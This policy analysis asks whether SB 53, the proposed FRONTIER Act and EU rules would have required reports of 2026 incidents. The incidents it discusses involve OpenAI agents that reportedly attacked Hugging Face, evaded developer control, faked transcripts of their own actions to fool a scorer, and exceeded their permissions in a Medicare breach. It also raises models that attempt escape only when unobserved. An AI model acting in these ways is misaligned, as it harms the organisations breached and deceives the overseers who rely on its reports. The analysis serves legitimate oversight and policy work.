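A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

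### The attack on Hugging Face

No court or regulator appears to have published a ruling on how SB 53 applies to the 2026 incidents, so what follows is inference from the law's text and the public facts.

OpenAI's agents carried out a cyberattack and evaded their developer's control, which are two of the three kinds of conduct in the definition of catastrophic risk. But the known damage is far below $1 billion. The definition covers a risk of mass harm, and mass harm did not happen, so it seems strained to argue that any harm from an autonomous cyberattack counts as a catastrophic risk materialising on a small scale.

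Most people would call the attack a loss of control, a term that SB 53 doesn't define. But the law counts a loss of control only if it causes bodily injury, and nobody is known to have been injured, so this category doesn't cover the attack either. The same requirement would exclude the attack even if the agents had reached the weights of a frontier model stored on Hugging Face's servers.

The case for a duty to report therefore rests on deception. The agents had falsified some transcripts of their own actions. OpenAI could reply that METR found only small, obvious fakes, or that the agents wanted to fool the test's automated scorer rather than escape monitoring. It could also reply that the agents were being evaluated, but that argument is weak because the exception covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception, and this one tested cybersecurity skills.

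The hardest part to prove is that the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. Hundreds of agents cooperating in an attack on a real company is good evidence that the risk was higher than OpenAI had thought. But SB 53 doesn't define how large an increase must be to count as material, and the attack may not be enough if the faked transcripts played little part in it. Proof would also be needed that the models involved had crossed the computing threshold.

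Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the attack, and that Scott Wiener, the legislator who wrote it, considers the narrower law a mistake. Pho is probably right about the coverage, though the faked transcripts leave some doubt. OpenAI may have filed a report anyway to be safe, and the public would not know.

The attack fits the EU code's category of a serious cybersecurity breach much better, and the five-day deadline would have started when OpenAI learned that its models were involved. The EU's duties apply to models on the European market, but it is less clear how they apply to a model that a company is still testing internally.

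### The Medicare breach

Based on what is public so far, SB 53 did not require a report of the Medicare breach. Nobody has reported an injury, or damage approaching $1 billion, and there is no public evidence that the agent deceived OpenAI.

The dates show how much difference a duty could have made if the incidents had qualified.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI knew of its agents' role | 20 July | By 12 August |
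| Report due under the FRONTIER Act, had it been law | 23 July | 15 August |
| Report due under SB 53 | 4 August | 27 August |
| OpenAI told the organisation affected | 20 July | 10 September |

Even a report filed with California on time might not have reached Australia. SB 53 lets state officials pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. It doesn't mention foreign governments or require developers to notify the organisations whose systems their models have entered. Services Australia needed the warning more than California did, because it could take the portal offline.

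SB 53's deadline also runs from discovery, and the law has no explicit rule about how hard a developer must look for incidents. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only by searching old agent runs. A rival that never runs such a search will find fewer incidents to report. In August 2026 OpenAI called for California to amend SB 53, including by requiring developers to monitor for serious incidents during training and evaluation (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). OpenAI has some self-interest in this, since it is already paying for a search that its competitors may be avoiding. It is still a good proposal, because a reporting requirement does little if developers don't have to look for incidents.

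### A federal bill that doesn't require harm

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the US House on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack. The bill defines a critical safety incident much as SB 53 does, but it counts stolen model weights and loss of control even when no one is killed or injured. Three of its four categories therefore require no harm.

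The bill doesn't define loss of control either. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute, interprets the term as covering any model that breaks out of its testing environment, and recommends that the sponsors add this definition to the bill. Under that reading, OpenAI would have had to report by 8 July, three days before the attack on Hugging Face began, because its staff learned on 5 July that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service.

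The government might well have done nothing in those three days. But to fill in the form, someone at OpenAI would have had to explain what the agents were doing, and might have connected the takeover with the earlier warnings.

It is less clear whether the Medicare breach would count as a loss of control. The agent was doing its assigned research but went further than it was allowed to. If every such overstep counts, developers will file a great many reports, but a definition limited to escapes from testing would exclude the Medicare breach.

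The FRONTIER Act's daily penalty would greatly strengthen the incentive to report. In the first section's example, an incident costs $10 million to disclose. With a fine of $1 million, the maximum under SB 53, reporting is cheaper on average than hiding the incident only if the chance of discovery is at least 91%. Under the bill, a company caught after 100 days could owe $100 million, and reporting would be cheaper on average if the chance of discovery was above about 9%. This assumes that a court would impose the maximum for every day.

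Congress had not passed the bill by December 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that by 1 December Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte. If the bill hasn't passed when the new Congress convenes in January, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

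Rep. Trahan's version would expand incident reporting and override only state laws that are less strict. The original would stop states from setting their own requirements for incident reporting, transparency and audits for catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. A rival bill, Rep. Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, would give developers seven days to report certain dangerous incidents to the Commerce Department. The department would then have 48 hours to tell Congress about the most serious ones, according to PYMNTS.

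### Who would audit the developers

SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but doesn't require an audit. New York's legislators dropped an audit requirement from the final RAISE Act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028.

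Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to hire an auditor every year. The developer would choose and pay the auditor, but neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the audit's result.

Gujarat's factories also chose and paid their auditors, with poor results. A ban on fees that depend on an audit's findings would stop the crudest form of influence, but an auditor who wants next year's contract would still have a reason to be lenient. The bill doesn't adopt the reforms that made Gujarat's auditors more honest, such as assigning auditors at random.

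Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also need a verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. This would apply to roughly five companies, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. At least every six months, the verifier would report to the department and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't edit the report first. The department would have to revoke the verifier's licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. That would give the verifier a good reason to be strict, although the developer would still choose which verifier to hire.

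Both kinds of checker would have a right to the records, staff and systems they reasonably needed, without redactions. METR had no such right when it investigated the Hugging Face attack. During the annual audit, however, the developer could restrict note-taking and require auditors to work on its premises.

The audit provisions don't explicitly require anyone to test whether the incident records are complete. The annual auditor would check whether the developer had followed its own safety framework, including its procedure for identifying critical safety incidents. A developer could pass the audit by following a poor procedure and still miss most of its incidents. The licensed verifier's broader task would include judging whether the developer's risk monitoring is adequate, and could reasonably extend to looking for missing incidents.

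To test whether a company's incident log is complete, an auditor could draw a random sample of agent runs, look for incidents and check how many are in the log. This works well for common incidents but badly for rare ones. If one run in 100,000 contains an incident, the auditor would have to examine about a million runs to find ten. For rare incidents, independently searching all the runs or planting simulated incidents would be more practical.

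### Employees and false statements

Employees may know about omissions that no auditor would find. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against certain employees who tell the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager that the company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that the disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to employees who use it and share the disclosures with directors every quarter.

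These protections have two gaps. They cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who found the German wiki by chance might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. And if an incident falls below SB 53's threshold, the company breaks no reporting rule by not disclosing it, and these protections may not cover an employee who does.

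The FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower protection. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the earlier draft included it, and that the bill would let any member of the public report an incident confidentially. An employee could use that channel but would have no new protection if the company found out.

Penalties for false statements can apply to a company that reports an incident but leaves out the worst part, as Cruise did. SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how they manage it, and forbids large developers to mislead people about whether they are following their safety frameworks. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. The ban isn't limited to official filings, so it could apply to a blog post. It would be less useful against a misleading account of something like the Medicare breach, because the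 company could say the breach had nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

The transparency section of the FRONTIER Act bans false statements only in the reports developers publish when releasing a model, and only if the developer knows the statement is inaccurate. The ban doesn't mention incident reports, so to punish a false one, prosecutors would have to rely on general laws against lying to the government.

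### Designs from nine industries

Wei and Heim compared incident reporting in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Like most mandatory systems in these industries, SB 53 mainly covers severe harm. But it has no voluntary channel for reporting near misses, which are up to 300 times as common as harmful events, by one estimate Wei and Heim cite. The Hugging Face attack could have been much worse, so it may have been a near miss under California's law.

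The FRONTIER Act would require AI developers to report some near misses. Wei and Heim find broad agreement that nobody should be punished for reporting their own near misses. The bill is partly consistent with this, because its reporting section penalises failure to report rather than the incident. But a report could still lead to a lawsuit or an emergency order restricting the model.

Aviation's confidential system is the usual model for voluntary incident reporting, but it hasn't always worked well in other industries. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a similar programme, also run by NASA, and only 23 of about 800 US railroads joined. Some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim suspect that AI developers would also be reluctant to take part, since they compete fiercely and already guard technical details. The AI industry also has almost no unions, which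 help run some of aviation's other programmes.

Developers' willingness to report also depends on who receives the reports. Wei and Heim note that people trust an agency more if it can't punish them, and that a regulator may avoid seeking out reports that would make it look bad. California's Office of Emergency Services has the advantage that it can't fine anyone itself. But the attorney general, who can sue for penalties, may also handle the reports, so developers won't feel safe admitting mistakes to the office.

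Several industries collect reports from many kinds of people, which provides the second list needed to estimate missing incidents. For example, poison centres, doctors, laboratories and farm workers contribute information on pesticide harm. SB 53 partly does this by letting the public report critical safety incidents, so Hugging Face could have filed its own report. Ordinary users probably won't use the channel much. In a European Commission poll, 81% of consumers who reported a problem with a product told the shop or service provider, and only 10% told a public authority. An AI developer's own complaint records would therefore be an important source for an auditor.

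### Objections to reporting laws

Vague thresholds are the most serious problem with the current texts. Two companies could honestly disagree about whether an agent that exceeds its permissions is out of control, and their incident totals would be as hard to compare as Uber's and Lyft's filings in California. Vagueness also helps companies that want to avoid reporting. Wei and Heim describe car makers that answered NHTSA's questions with confusing language and denied that defects were related to safety. Regulators could reduce the problem by publishing worked examples and updating them as new kinds of incident appear.

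A broader definition might produce too many reports. If agents exceed their permissions in minor ways thousands of times a day, reporting each case individually would make the important ones hard to find. A regulator could ask for individual reports when an agent enters another organisation's systems or disables a safeguard, and monthly totals for everything else. A government office could manage the serious cases, because the 100 or more organisations that OpenAI has notified are few compared with the thousands of crash reports that NHTSA receives each year.

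Reports can also leak dangerous information. An account of how an agent broke into a server might help someone else do the same. SB 53 therefore exempts reports from public records requests and limits access to reports on internal use. This secrecy is sensible for technical details but excessive for basic counts. With only a handful of developers, readers will learn little about any one of them from an anonymised yearly total. The state could name the companies without explaining how the attacks worked.

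Filing a report takes little work. California's form asks for the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short plain description and whether it involved internal use. Detecting incidents takes far more work, as OpenAI's search of its old agent runs shows. But only well-funded organisations can train models of this size, and they need to know what their agents are doing whether or not a law requires it.

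Fear of lawsuits is a better reason for caution. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72% of doctors said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts couldn't obtain the reports. They also warn that companies may keep fewer records if they expect opponents to use them in court. SB 53 protects reports from public records requests but not from use in lawsuits. Full protection might bring in more reports, but it could also weaken the court process that exposed Uber's 400,181 trips. A compromise would be to shield the reports but leave the underlying logs available to courts.

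There is also a risk specific to AI. *Congress moves at tech pace* warns that a developer under pressure to reduce escapes could train its models to stop trying to escape, or could end up with models that try only when nobody is watching. The number of reports would fall in both cases. This is a good reason to have outsiders test the models, but reports are still worth collecting because without them a developer would have even less reason to fix the problem.

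Developers also complain, with some justification, about conflicting deadlines. They could soon have to report the same incident to New York within 72 hours of one triggering event and to California within 15 days of another, with different deadlines again in Europe. Such requirements can multiply, as they have in cybersecurity, where Wei and Heim count at least 45 federal reporting requirements across 22 US agencies, some of them duplicates. California can already accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal rule, and Davis Polk notes that New York can approve federal alternatives too. A shared form would help in the meantime. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center takes a single report of an oil spill or a rail accident and passes it to the agencies responsible, and an AI developer could file once in the same way.
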